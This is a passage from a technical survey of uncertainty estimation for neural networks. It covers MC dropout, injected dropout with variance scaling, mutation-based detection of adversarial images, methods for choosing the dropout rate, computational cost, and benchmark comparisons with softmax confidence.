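|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed inputs | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.359 | 0.269 | 0.596 | 0.208 |
| Injected dropout | 0.882 | 0.376 | 0.404 | 0.303 | 0.677 | 0.284 |
| Injected noise | 0.780 | 0.288 | 0.055 | 0.216 | 0.708 | 0.288 |
| MC dropout | 0.936 | 0.379 | 0.512 | 0.322 | 0.469 | 0.134 |
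| Deep ensemble of 8 | 0.694 | 0.326 | 0.048 | 0.206 | – | – |

Mi and colleagues conclude that their methods are comparable to, or better than, those that require training. For injected dropout, the evidence of better performance comes from the depth results, where the comparison was uneven. The released depth network had a single dropout layer, close to its output, so MC dropout could vary only that layer, while injected dropout could be placed anywhere. Mi and colleagues expect that a network retrained with dropout in its middle layers would do about as well as injected dropout. On super-resolution, where they retrained the networks and tried several positions, injected dropout did slightly worse than MC dropout with SRGAN, and the gap was larger with SRResNet.

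The score is much better at identifying images with high error than individual pixels with high error. For super-resolution, the image-level correlations rest on only 14 images, so small differences between them mean little. The pixel-level correlations draw on far more data but are low. A correlation of 0.284 means the variance accounts for about 8% of the variation in error from pixel to pixel.

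Mi and colleagues also report each method at the best setting they found, after trying noise levels and dropout rates from 0.01 to 0.5 in several places. The settings mattered a great deal. The variance tracked the error best when the average of the perturbed outputs was still nearly as accurate as the ordinary output, a property they call tolerability. Dropout was most tolerable in the middle layers, where many values carry overlapping information. Noise could work in any layer if it was weak enough. A developer would need the true answers for some test cases to check whether a setting is tolerable.

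For classifiers, they recommend the entropy of the ordinary softmax output, which is simpler and correlated better with the loss than MC dropout did in all three of their tests (0.669 against 0.537 on CIFAR-100, for example). This supports using internal perturbation mainly where a network has no softmax output. Even there, sampling is not the only option, since *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) estimates the uncertainty of trained depth networks from gradients, without retraining or repeated passes.

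### Injected dropout and its scale

A score that tracks errors can still be too large or too small to use as an error bar. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, attribute this problem to the dropout rate. A finished network's weights are fixed, so the developer sets the spread by choosing the rate. Raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.1 makes the spread about ten times as wide, according to the earlier formula for a linear unit.

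Changing the dropout rate also changes the accuracy of the forward passes. A network trained with dropout has learned to work with missing units, but one trained without it can deteriorate quickly as the rate rises. A low rate gives error bars that are far too narrow, but a high rate gives bad predictions. Ledda and colleagues argue that this leaves only a small range of useful rates, or possibly none.

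Their remedy is to keep the rate low and multiply the variance by a constant C, which they fit on validation data:

C = (1/N) Σ_n (squared error of case n) / (variance of case n)

Suppose three validation cases have variances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and squared errors of 1, 1 and 6. The ratios are 100, 50 and 150. Their mean, C, is 100, so the scaled variances are 1, 2 and 4. A C above 1 means the spread was too small on average. If each error follows a normal distribution, this value of C gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the validation data at a given rate.

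The complete procedure inserts dropout layers into the trained network and runs several passes over the validation data at each candidate rate. For each rate it computes C and the negative log-likelihood after scaling. The developer keeps the rate with the lowest value and multiplies every later variance by the C that belongs to it. (Rate-In, a later method, instead adjusts the injected rate layer by layer.)

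At a given rate, scaling does not change which cases a monitor flags first, but it can improve the choice of rate. Without scaling, choosing the rate by likelihood selects one that gives a spread of the right size. Because scaling corrects the size separately, the selected rate can instead be one at which the spread follows the errors more closely.

The formula is sensitive to confident errors because it averages ratios. Adding a fourth case with a variance of 0.0001 and a squared error of 1 would raise C in the example from 100 to 2,575 and make every error bar about five times as wide.

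Ledda and colleagues compared injected and trained-in dropout on eight regression datasets that were the same as, or similar to, those Gal and Ghahramani had used. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the protein data, and the dropout rates ran from 0.001 to 0.5. Without scaling, the lowest rates gave very poor likelihoods on almost every dataset. With scaling, the likelihood remained steady even at these rates, and injected dropout did better than trained-in dropout. Injected dropout was also more accurate on average, and its error bars could be well calibrated.

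Injected dropout had an advantage because the networks were small. Training with dropout removes part of a network's capacity, and a layer of 50 units has little capacity to lose, so the networks trained with it underfitted the data, as Ledda and colleagues acknowledge. Larger networks might lose less accuracy from training with dropout and gain more robustness to missing units, so the ranking could reverse.

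Ledda and colleagues' experiments with larger networks don't settle the question, because they tested only injected dropout. The task was to count people in surveillance images from five benchmarks. The network produces a map of crowd density whose values sum to the count. They placed dropout before every convolutional layer except the first. Errors grew exponentially at the dropout rates from the earlier experiments, so they dropped only 0.1% to 1% of values in each pass.

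Scaling again improved the likelihood greatly, but the error bars were still badly calibrated. Ledda and colleagues measured calibration by checking how often the true value fell inside intervals meant to contain it 10% of the time, 20% of the time and so on. The average gap between the intended and actual shares was above 0.3 in most cases, where 0.5 is the worst possible. They then searched for a different constant that balances intervals that are too wide against those that are too narrow. This brought the calibration much closer to ideal and made the likelihood only slightly worse. Since no single constant gives both the best likelihood and the best calibration, a developer has to decide which matters more.

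In some crowd images, the network predicted a few people where there were none, and these regions often combined a low predicted density with a high spread. Ledda and colleagues propose removing such regions automatically, but they show only examples and don't count how many correct detections this would also remove.

Researchers already apply the method beyond the evidence for it. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) cites Ledda and colleagues to justify injecting dropout into pretrained networks that outline brain tumours. These networks classify each pixel or voxel, but Ledda and colleagues tested the method only on regression and left classification for future work.

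### Mutating the network itself

Software engineers test a test suite by planting small faults in a program and checking whether the tests notice them, a technique called mutation testing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, adapted it to monitor a network in use. They make many slightly faulty copies of a classifier, called mutants, and count how often the mutants disagree with the original. They used four kinds of mutation:

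- Gaussian fuzzing replaces randomly chosen weights with draws from a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation as the layer's weights.
- Weight shuffling rearranges the weights of randomly chosen units.
- Neuron switching exchanges the weights of units within a layer.
- Activation inversion multiplies the weights of randomly chosen units by −1.

The changes affected 1% to 5% of a 236-unit network for handwritten digits and 0.3% to 0.7% of a 7,914-unit CIFAR-10 network. Wang and colleagues discarded every mutant whose test accuracy fell below 90% of the original network's. This filter serves the same purpose as tolerability in Mi and colleagues' method, removing mutants whose disagreement would mostly reflect damage.

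The score for an input is its label change rate, which is the variation ratio measured against the original network's answer:

label change rate = (mutants that give a different label from the original) / (all mutants)

Suppose the original network labels a photograph as a dog. Of 500 mutants, 340 also label it as a dog, 120 as a cat and 40 as something else. The label change rate is 160/500, or 0.32.

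The table shows average label change rates for 500 mutants with inverted activations. The mutation rate was 5% for the digits and 0.5% for CIFAR-10. Five rows are for adversarial images, which Wang and colleagues made with well-known attacks.

| Input | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Naturally misclassified | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| FGSM (one step on all pixels) | 54.5% | 27.9% |
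| JSMA (large changes to a few pixels) | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| C&W (smallest change, by optimisation) | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| DeepFool (shortest way across the boundary) | 50.3% | 47.7% |
| Black-box (made on a substitute network) | 54.0% | 21.7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the inputs are to a class boundary. An attack usually changes an image just enough to push it across the boundary between two classes. Each mutant has a slightly different boundary, so an image close to the original boundary often ends up on the other side. Ordinary mistakes near a boundary would often change label too. A mistake deep inside the wrong region would keep its label, and the average misclassified image did keep its wrong label in about two-thirds of the mutants.

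Stronger mutation raised the label-change rates for every group but narrowed the relative difference between them. On CIFAR-10, misclassified images changed labels about eight times as often as correctly classified ones at a mutation rate of 0.3%, and about five times as often at 0.7%.

### Stopping early

Running 500 mutants on every input would be slow, and clear cases don't need so many. Wang and colleagues therefore use a sequential probability ratio test, which examines one mutant at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. It compares two possible label change rates, a just below the threshold and b just above it. After n mutants and z label changes, it computes

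ratio = [a^z (1 − a)^(n−z)] / [b^z (1 − b)^(n−z)]

The test divides the probability of the observed changes if the true rate is a by their probability if it is b. With both error limits at 5%, it flags the input when this ratio falls to 1/19 and accepts it when the ratio rises to 19. Otherwise, it continues with another mutant.

On CIFAR-10 the threshold was about 6%, slightly above the average for correctly classified images, with a and b 10% below and above it. Each label change multiplies the ratio by 0.82, and each agreement by 1.013. Fifteen changes in a row are enough to flag an image, but accepting it takes more than 230 agreements in a row. The photograph with a label change rate of 0.32 would need roughly 55 mutants. The test therefore takes longer on ordinary inputs, which are usually far more common than suspicious ones.

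The 5% limits apply to judging whether an input's label change rate exceeds the threshold, not whether the network is wrong. With inverted activations, the test caught 90.6% of the attacked and misclassified CIFAR-10 images, using 86 mutants on average, but it also flagged 26% of the correctly classified ones. On 1,000 ordinary test images, of which this network gets about 95 wrong, it would raise about 235 false alarms. On the digits, it caught 96.4% and flagged about 10% of the correct answers. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors.

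Making one acceptable CIFAR-10 mutant took 9 to 16 seconds, so a working system would have to prepare mutants in advance. With stored mutants, Wang and colleagues could check an image within a tenth of a second.

Mutating the network had no clear advantage over mutating the input for detecting naturally misclassified images. *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) had earlier counted label changes after small random changes to the image. That method had an AUROC of 0.970 for the digits and 0.915 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.969 and 0.919 for inverted activations. Mutating the input also works on a network that a developer can only query.

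Neither comparison includes maximum softmax probability, the most important omission for anyone who wants to catch ordinary errors. Kalita and Singh found that it had an average AUROC of 0.920 across 14 other CIFAR-10 networks. Figures from different networks aren't strictly comparable, but nothing here suggests that dozens of mutants detect natural errors better than one ordinary pass. The case for mutants is stronger for adversarial images, although such detectors generally do worse against an attacker who knows about them and can look for wrong answers that stay stable across mutants.

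### Repairing the copies after perturbing them

Discarding bad mutants and keeping the noise weak both limit the damage by limiting the perturbation. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) instead allows large perturbations and then repairs their effect on familiar data. The method randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer by least squares so that the next layer passes on nearly the same values as before on a sample of training data. The repair needs no labels because its target is the original network's values. Repeating both steps with new random changes gives an ensemble.

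Suppose a perturbation raises a unit's value by 1 on every familiar image. The repair can cancel this by lowering a constant in the next layer. If the same perturbation raises the value by 5 on an unfamiliar image, the repair removes only 1, and the other 4 still affect the output. Another random perturbation would leave a different remainder, so the copies' predictions for that image differ. In Quint's experiments on predicting the motion of simulated robots, uncorrected random changes worsened predictions on familiar data, while corrected copies gave predictions close to the original network's on that data and showed higher uncertainty far from the training data.

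*TULiP* (2025) starts from a similar idea, defining uncertainty as how much the network would have differed if it had been perturbed shortly before the end of training and then trained to completion. Repeating the training takes a lot of compute, so the method computes an upper limit on this difference without retraining.

Quint's analysis also shows that the copies can agree on an unfamiliar input even though their outputs for it have no good basis. This happens when the changes on familiar data correctly predict the change on that input, because the repair then works there too. In the example, the monitor would not flag an unfamiliar image on which the unit's value also rose by 1.

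The repair also makes the copies less useful for catching ordinary mistakes, because the least-squares fit makes them reproduce the original network's behaviour on familiar data, including its wrong answers. To flag a familiar image that the original misclassifies, the monitor needs copies that disagree with the original about it, and the fit reduces that disagreement.

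## How should the dropout rate, its place and the number of passes be chosen?

A monitor's scores depend on its settings as well as on the network. The dropout rate matters most because it changes the size of every spread, as it did for the linear unit. A threshold chosen at one rate can therefore flag far too many or too few predictions at another, even if the scores rank the predictions just as well.

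For a monitor, resetting the threshold on validation data corrects this. Error bars need to be rescaled, as with injected dropout. In a deep network, the rate also affects accuracy and the order of the scores, and rescaling cannot correct either effect.

### What else changes the spread

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, extended Osband's analysis of a linear network that estimates an average. With K units, a dropout rate of p and an average of ȳ in the training data, the variance of the trained network's passes is

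variance = K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)²

They checked the formula on a network of 500 units, using 3,200 values with an average of 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.050. The measured variance was 0.058 when the noise in the data had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when the standard deviation was 10. An exact calculation would make the uncertainty about the average ten times as large for the noisier data. Raising the dropout rate to 0.5 had a much larger effect than the extra noise, increasing the variances to 0.214 and 0.249.

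In the formula, the spread also depends on the width of the network. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 7% of the output with 50 units and 2% with 500. A developer who copies a rate from a small network to a large one may therefore get much narrower error bars.

The standard deviation also grows in proportion to the output. A network that predicts house prices could produce ten times the spread for a house worth ten times as much, even if its typical error in pounds were the same for both. Verdoja and Kyrki saw this scaling in a small nonlinear network too. The scaling is strongest when dropout comes just before the last linear layer, and nonlinear layers after the dropout can reduce it. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest keeping dropout in the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

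In another of their tests, the spread between passes disappeared. The training targets were noisy values around 0.5 for every input, and the last layer could add a learned constant, called a bias. Training reduced all the weights to zero and stored the answer in the bias, which dropout does not affect, so every pass gave the same output. Without the bias, the spread returned and depended on the dropout rate. Real tasks rarely have a constant answer, but part of an answer could still be stored in the bias and add nothing to the spread.

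### Searching for a rate

The most direct way to choose a rate is to train a network at each candidate rate, run stochastic passes on validation data and keep the rate with the highest log-likelihood. Because log-likelihood also rewards accuracy, the uncertainty scores at that rate may not be the best at ranking errors above correct predictions. A developer who needs only a monitor could compare the candidates by AUGRC instead.

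Choosing a separate rate for each layer can require training many networks. With five candidate rates for each of four layers, there are 5⁴ = 625 to train. Gal and colleagues note that researchers therefore try only a few values, and many computer vision networks use 0.5. The benchmark of Hofman and colleagues also uses 0.5, with 100 passes. *UAT-LITE* (2026) sets different rates for different parts of a transformer, the design behind most language models: 0.1 for the embeddings that represent words, 0.2 for attention layers and 0.3 for feed-forward layers.

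*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* replaces grid search with three other search algorithms. Grey wolf optimisation and particle swarm optimisation move a group of candidate settings towards the best ones found so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process to the results and uses it to choose which settings to try next. For images, the search covered only two dropout rates and the sizes of two hidden layers, all in a small network on top of fixed features from a pretrained one.

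The search minimised the classification loss plus a penalty on the predictive entropy of each pass. The paper presents the penalty as a way to make wrong answers uncertain and right answers confident, but the printed formula penalises entropy on every prediction, right or wrong.

One measure was "uncertainty accuracy", the share of predictions that are either right and accepted or wrong and flagged. On heart scans with features from a ResNet50 network, standard MC dropout scored 94.25%, and the three searches scored between 98.18% and 98.53%. The calibration error fell from 1.97% with standard MC dropout to between 0.80% and 1.16% with the searches.

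The gain in uncertainty accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a monitor that never flags anything scores the same as the network's ordinary accuracy. The monitor in the first section's example scores 89%, while flagging nothing would score 90%. On the heart scans, only Bayesian optimisation beat this baseline (98.53% against 98.25%). The main improvement over standard MC dropout may therefore be fewer false alarms.

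The results don't show a best rate either. With features from another network, DenseNet121, the searches chose the pairs 0.40/0.17, 0.22/0.39 and 0.50/0.24 as rates for the two layers, but the three accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other. The layer sizes also changed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rates from that of a different network.

### Learning the rate during training

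Concrete Dropout avoids the search by adjusting each layer's rate along with its weights. Ordinary masks make this difficult. To decide whether to drop a unit, the software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and drops the unit if u is above 1 − p. A tiny change in p almost never changes the outcome, so the error gives training no slope to follow. Gal and colleagues replace the abrupt switch with a steep, smooth curve:

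z = sigmoid( [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / t ), with sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

Here z is the fraction of the unit's value that the mask removes, and the temperature t sets how steep the curve is. With p = 0.2 and t = 0.1, z is almost 0 at u = 0.5 and almost 1 at u = 0.9. At u = 0.8, z is 0.50, and raising p to 0.21 increases it to 0.65. Because z changes smoothly with p, training can compute how p affects the error. Only about 7% of draws give a z between 0.1 and 0.9, so the masks still act much like ordinary ones.

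On MNIST, as in the straight-line experiment, the learned dropout rates fell as the training set grew, but unevenly across layers. In a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero, while those in the later layers changed little. Wider networks had higher rates in every layer except the first.

Learned dropout rates did about as well as hand-tuned ones in a large network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 65.8% without dropout, 67.2% with a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 and 67.4% with learned rates. Both dropout versions used stochastic passes. Calibration also improved. Starting rates anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 led to similar final rates, so a developer would not need to repeat training runs that take days.

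The results on nine small regression datasets were more mixed. Concrete Dropout had a better log-likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on only one of them, or on four after a final adjustment of the noise precision. It also still needed some tuning. Gal and colleagues set the constant in the length-scale by hand for each dataset, using validation performance, though one constant is much easier to search for than a separate rate for every layer.

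### Setting rates for each input

Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-In*, choose rates after training, for dropout injected into a finished network. Instead of fixing the rate, they fix how much information each layer may lose. The measure is the mutual information I between the network's input and the layer's values, which is different from the mutual information between passes that serves as an uncertainty score. The relative loss is

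loss = (I without dropout − I with dropout) / I without dropout

For each input, the procedure is:

1. Apply dropout to the first layer at a starting rate and estimate the loss.
2. Lower the rate if the loss is above the limit ε, and raise it otherwise.
3. Repeat until the loss is within 0.01 of ε or the software has made 30 attempts.
4. Do the same for each later layer in turn.
5. Keep the resulting rates fixed and run the usual stochastic passes.

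Suppose a layer shares 2.0 bits of information with the input and ε, the target fractional loss, is 0.10, so dropout should leave 1.8 bits. If a dropout rate of 0.10 leaves 1.6 bits, the fractional loss is 0.20 and the rate has to fall. A rate of 0.03 might leave 1.9 bits, a fractional loss of 0.05, and the rate would then have to rise.

The procedure needs no labels, but the developer has to choose ε. Zeevi and colleagues suggest keeping the loss below 10%, based on their experiments. The measure also includes input details that don't affect the answer, so the same loss can harm one network more than another.

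A synthetic test of Rate-In used 100 noisy points from a sine curve and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Each method's score was the average width of its 95% intervals divided by the share of true values inside them, so a lower score was better. Rate-In had the lowest score at all five noise levels and for every size of training set.

Intervals that are too narrow can score better (lower) on this ratio. An interval of width 2 that contains 95% of the values has a ratio of 2.1, while one of width 0.5 that contains half of them has a ratio of 1.0. The result therefore shows that Rate-In's intervals were narrower relative to their coverage, but not that they contained the true value 95% of the time.

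The tests on medical images used published networks for kidney cells (TissueMNIST), bowel tissue (PathMNIST) and blood cells (BloodMNIST). In the table, Rate-In's ε has the same value as the constant dropout rate. Each entry gives the accuracy, with the average accuracy as the monitor rejects more and more cases in brackets.

| | No dropout | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, Rate-In | 0.68 | 0.68 (0.84) | 0.64 (0.80) | 0.48 (0.59) |
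| Kidney, constant | 0.68 | 0.53 (0.67) | 0.31 (0.37) | 0.09 (0.25) |
| Bowel, Rate-In | 0.90 | 0.90 (0.98) | 0.88 (0.97) | 0.75 (0.91) |
| Bowel, constant | 0.90 | 0.87 (0.96) | 0.75 (0.91) | 0.41 (0.56) |
| Blood, Rate-In | 0.97 | 0.96 (0.99) | 0.93 (0.99) | 0.82 (0.92) |
| Blood, constant | 0.97 | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.58 (0.75) |

Rate-In protects the network from too high a dropout rate, but it isn't necessarily a better monitor than well-chosen constant dropout. Constant dropout at 0.05 did better than Rate-In at 0.20 on bowel tissue, and the two methods were equal at 0.05 on blood cells in the bracketed measure. The kidney network might need a constant rate below 0.05, the lowest tested. The comparison also leaves out maximum softmax probability.

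The results for outlining organs and tumours depended on the target. For one zone of the prostate, Rate-In at ε = 0.10 had less than half the calibration error of constant dropout at rate 0.10 (0.0049 against 0.0107). It also concentrated more uncertainty at the boundary, where doctors often disagree. For liver tumours, the calibration errors were almost identical. At the two higher settings, another dropout method concentrated slightly more uncertainty at the tumour boundary than Rate-In did.

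Choosing the rates took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per image for classification. For outlining, it took 10 to 36 seconds on average and 96 seconds at worst. Sometimes the search failed because earlier layers had already lost more information than a later layer was allowed to lose, so even a rate of zero could not meet the limit. Zeevi and colleagues suggest computing typical rates in advance on training or validation data, which would save time but give up some or all of the adjustment to each input.

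### Dropout in the last layers only

If only the last layers contain dropout, the network can compute everything before them once and repeat only the rest. When a share f of the computation comes before the first dropout layer, T stochastic passes take as much computation as f + (1 − f)T ordinary passes. For T = 50, that is about 3.5 ordinary passes when f = 0.95 and 25.5 when f = 0.5.

The disadvantage of using dropout only in the last layers is that every pass starts from the same internal representation. If the early layers represent an unfamiliar animal as a typical ape, the passes can't reveal the mistake. In the depth-estimation tests described earlier, dropout in a single layer near the output tracked image error less closely than injected dropout did.

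The best layers for dropout differed between experiments. In the street-scene network, Concrete Dropout learned higher rates for the second and last layers and rates near zero for the first and middle layers. An earlier grid search on a similar network had found that dropout worked best in the middle layers. Zeevi and colleagues found that dropout removed the most information from the later half of a network that outlines the prostate, but that in three networks for ordinary photographs the early layers lost about half their information at rates of 0.05 to 0.15. A developer would therefore have to compare a few placements on validation data.

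A small ensemble can also share one early network. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes repulsive last-layer ensembles, which have several final layers on one network and a term in the training objective that pushes their predictions apart. These ensembles ran faster than all the other methods in Klein's comparison, including MC dropout and deep ensembles.

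### How many passes are enough?

More passes reduce the sampling error, the part of a score that would change with a different set of random masks. If the outputs have a true standard deviation of s, the mean of T passes typically has an error of s/√T. For example, if a network's steering angles have a standard deviation of 2 degrees across passes, the error of their mean is typically 2/√T degrees. The estimated standard deviation has a typical relative error of about 1/√(2(T − 1)) when the outputs roughly follow a normal distribution.

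| Passes | Typical error of the mean | Typical error of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63° | 0.47° (24%) |
| 50 | 0.28° | 0.20° (10%) |
| 100 | 0.20° | 0.14° (7%) |
| 1,000 | 0.06° | 0.04° (2%) |

Halving either error takes about four times as many passes. The extra passes help mostly with borderline cases, because an error of 24% could easily change the decision when the spread is just above the threshold but would rarely change it when the spread is three times the threshold.

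Estimates from only a few passes are less reliable when the spread comes from a rare event. If an answer depends on a single unit and the dropout rate is 0.1, there is a 35% chance that ten passes all keep the unit, which makes the estimated spread zero. With 50 passes, the chance is 0.5%.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of binary classifiers, uses 200 passes and reports no significant change in the results with 50 or 500. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), which studies a kind of brain tumour, tests dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.6 with 10 to 100 passes. It treats the number of passes as sufficient once adding more changes the average uncertainty little. That average can settle while individual patients' scores are still noisy, because random errors in the scores cancel out. A stricter check would repeat the whole procedure with new dropout masks and count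 how many patients move from one side of the threshold to the other.

Running more passes gives a more precise estimate of the spread that the masks produce, but it does not correct a badly chosen dropout rate. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) develops estimators that reduce the computation needed to estimate that spread.

### Time and memory

The table compares the main costs. The third row assumes that 95% of the computation comes before the first dropout layer.

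| | Training runs | Sets of weights | Cost per input, in ordinary passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MC dropout, 50 passes | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Last-layer dropout, 50 passes | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

MC dropout takes less computation to train than an ensemble but can take far more in use. Suppose training takes 100 rounds over 50,000 images, and each training step on an image takes as much computation as three ordinary passes. One training run then equals 15 million passes, so the four extra runs for an ensemble of five networks equal 60 million. MC dropout with 50 passes per input needs 45 more than the ensemble, so its total computation exceeds the ensemble's after about 1.3 million inputs. A camera recording 30 images per second would reach that number in about 12 hours.

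The delay before each answer may matter more than the total computation. If one pass takes 4 milliseconds, 50 passes in sequence take 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres. Running the passes as one batch can shorten the delay, but the processor must hold up to 50 sets of intermediate values in memory at once.

### Stopping early and running passes in parallel

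A fixed number of passes wastes computation on easy inputs and may be too small for difficult ones. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (2026) proposes stopping as soon as the passes are enough to make the required decision. For example, if the monitor accepts answers with an average probability of at least 0.90, the passes can stop once an interval around the estimated average lies entirely above or below 0.90.

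Ordinary confidence intervals aren't suitable for deciding when to stop, because each check is another chance to stop on a misleading run of passes. With a 95% interval and ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true average is about 19%. The paper instead uses confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that keep their guarantee however often the software checks them. In its experiments, easy inputs needed fewer passes, which reduced total inference time while keeping decisions reliable. The guarantee covers only the sampling error, so the network can still make wrong predictions with high confidence.

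Several processors can also share the passes, since no pass depends on the result of another. In *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026) give each graphics processor a copy of the network and a share of the random samples. They increased the number of samples along with the number of processors, so perfect scaling would keep the running time constant. The running time of an image network stayed nearly constant with up to 16 processors. A weather network with over 200 million weights kept more than 90% of the ideal efficiency on four processors and 80% on eight. Both networks used random weights instead of dropout.

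Their MC dropout test was less successful. The network for forecasting electricity consumption had only two hidden layers of 128 units, and efficiency fell sharply beyond four processors because communication took longer than the calculations. These measurements are from training, when the processors must exchange weight updates at every step. A monitor in use only has to collect the outputs, so it might scale better. Spreading the passes over more processors still reduces only the delay, not the total computation.

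## How well do the scores find wrong answers on familiar data?

Running twenty or more passes per input is worthwhile only if the resulting score ranks errors above correct answers better than maximum softmax probability, which takes one pass. For classifiers on ordinary test data, the main comparisons show little or no such advantage for MC dropout. Complete systems do differ in these comparisons, but much of the difference often comes from how many errors each network makes rather than how well its score ranks them.

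### Four image tasks

In 2021, Weiss and Tonella tested MC dropout as a supervisor on four image classification tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet. In 2022, they extended the study and reran its experiments. The traffic signs are the most realistic set because they come from several sources, include many poor-quality images and cover some signs far more often than others. They trained networks for the first three tasks and used eight pretrained networks for ImageNet.

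They scored the ordinary single pass in three ways: by maximum softmax probability, by the gap between the two largest softmax values, and by softmax entropy. For MC dropout, they ran up to 100 passes and used the variation ratio, predictive entropy, mutual information or the average softmax value of the chosen class. They applied the same four scores to deep ensembles of up to 50 networks, except on ImageNet.

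For each score, Weiss and Tonella set thresholds meant to give false alarms on 1%, 5% or 10% of the correct answers in the validation data. They then measured coverage and the accuracy among accepted predictions, which they call supervised accuracy. The table gives their 2022 results on ordinary test images at the 10% setting, with coverage in brackets.

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet |
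|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, maximum softmax | 1.00 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.96 (0.74) | 0.84 (0.79) |
| One pass, softmax entropy | 1.00 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.98 (0.71) | 0.83 (0.80) |
| MC dropout, average softmax | 1.00 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.98 (0.69) | 0.85 (0.78) |
| MC dropout, variation ratio | 1.00 (0.87) | 0.90 (0.83) | 0.98 (0.69) | 0.84 (0.78) |
| MC dropout, predictive entropy | 1.00 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.69) | 0.83 (0.79) |
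| MC dropout, mutual information | 0.99 (0.87) | 0.88 (0.85) | 0.98 (0.69) | 0.82 (0.81) |
| Deep ensemble, average softmax | 1.00 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.83) | 0.99 (0.68) | – |

The comparison between one pass and MC dropout has unusually few confounds because both used the same trained weights. Without a monitor, their accuracies differed by at most one percentage point on each task, so any larger difference between the two in the table must come from the scores.

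On digits and CIFAR-10, the best MC dropout scores found wrong answers almost exactly as well as maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet, the average softmax value over the passes detected about 55% of the errors, compared with about 51% for maximum softmax probability, each with false alarms on about 10% of the correct answers. That gain may be real, but it is small given how many passes it takes.

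On traffic signs, MC dropout had higher accuracy among accepted predictions, 98% against 96%, but it also rejected more. The figures imply that it rejected roughly 15% of correct answers, although the threshold was meant to reject 10%. The softmax entropy of a single pass reached the same 98% and accepted slightly more images, so using a stricter threshold on an ordinary network worked at least as well as sampling.

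### A measure that rewards accepting errors

Weiss and Tonella ranked the methods by a combined measure, the S₁ score:

S₁ = 2 / (1/accuracy among accepted + 1/coverage)

On traffic signs, maximum softmax probability has an S₁ of 0.84. MC dropout has 0.81 because its lower coverage outweighs its higher accuracy. A more general version of the score has an adjustable constant β, and setting it below 1 gives accuracy more weight.

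S₁ can compare monitors with similar false-alarm rates, but it is a poor guide to whether a monitor is useful. A system that accepts every CIFAR-10 image has an accuracy of 0.82 and a coverage of 1, which gives an S₁ of 0.90, higher than the 0.86 of every MC dropout monitor in the table. Coverage also counts wrong predictions that the monitor accepts, so missing an error raises coverage even as it lowers accuracy.

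The measure also favours the variation ratio, which has few possible values and so often can't match a target false-alarm rate. On digits, the deep ensemble's variation ratio accepted 95% of images and had an S₁ of 0.97, while the ensemble's other scores accepted 88% and had an S₁ of 0.93. These figures imply that the variation ratio raised false alarms on only about 4% of correct answers. It ranked high there because its threshold was looser, and accuracy on the images it accepted was lower (98%, against nearly 100% for the average softmax value).

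In the 2021 study, maximum softmax probability had an average rank of 5.1 among 11 combinations of network and score on the first three tasks, ahead of the four MC dropout scores, which ranked between 5.8 and 6.4. Weiss and Tonella concluded that the simple approach had outperformed MC dropout. They repeated this in 2022, when the evidence was weaker. Among 15 combinations, maximum softmax probability ranked 6.2 and the MC dropout scores ranked between 6.1 and 7.3. These averages also include corrupted images, so they do not measure performance on familiar data alone.

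### Deep ensembles and corrupted images

Deep ensembles ranked well overall, which agrees with a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble was right on 86% of images before any rejection, compared with 82% for one network, and this alone would have raised its results. But the ensemble also seems to have ranked its predictions better by uncertainty. It caught about 64% of its errors, while maximum softmax probability caught about half of the single network's errors at a similar false-alarm rate.

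The 2022 study added networks with Flipout layers, which give each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. Replacing ordinary layers with Flipout layers lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 70%, and some training runs on traffic signs reached only 6% accuracy. Weiss and Tonella attribute this to replacing the layers directly without retuning, not to random weights in general.

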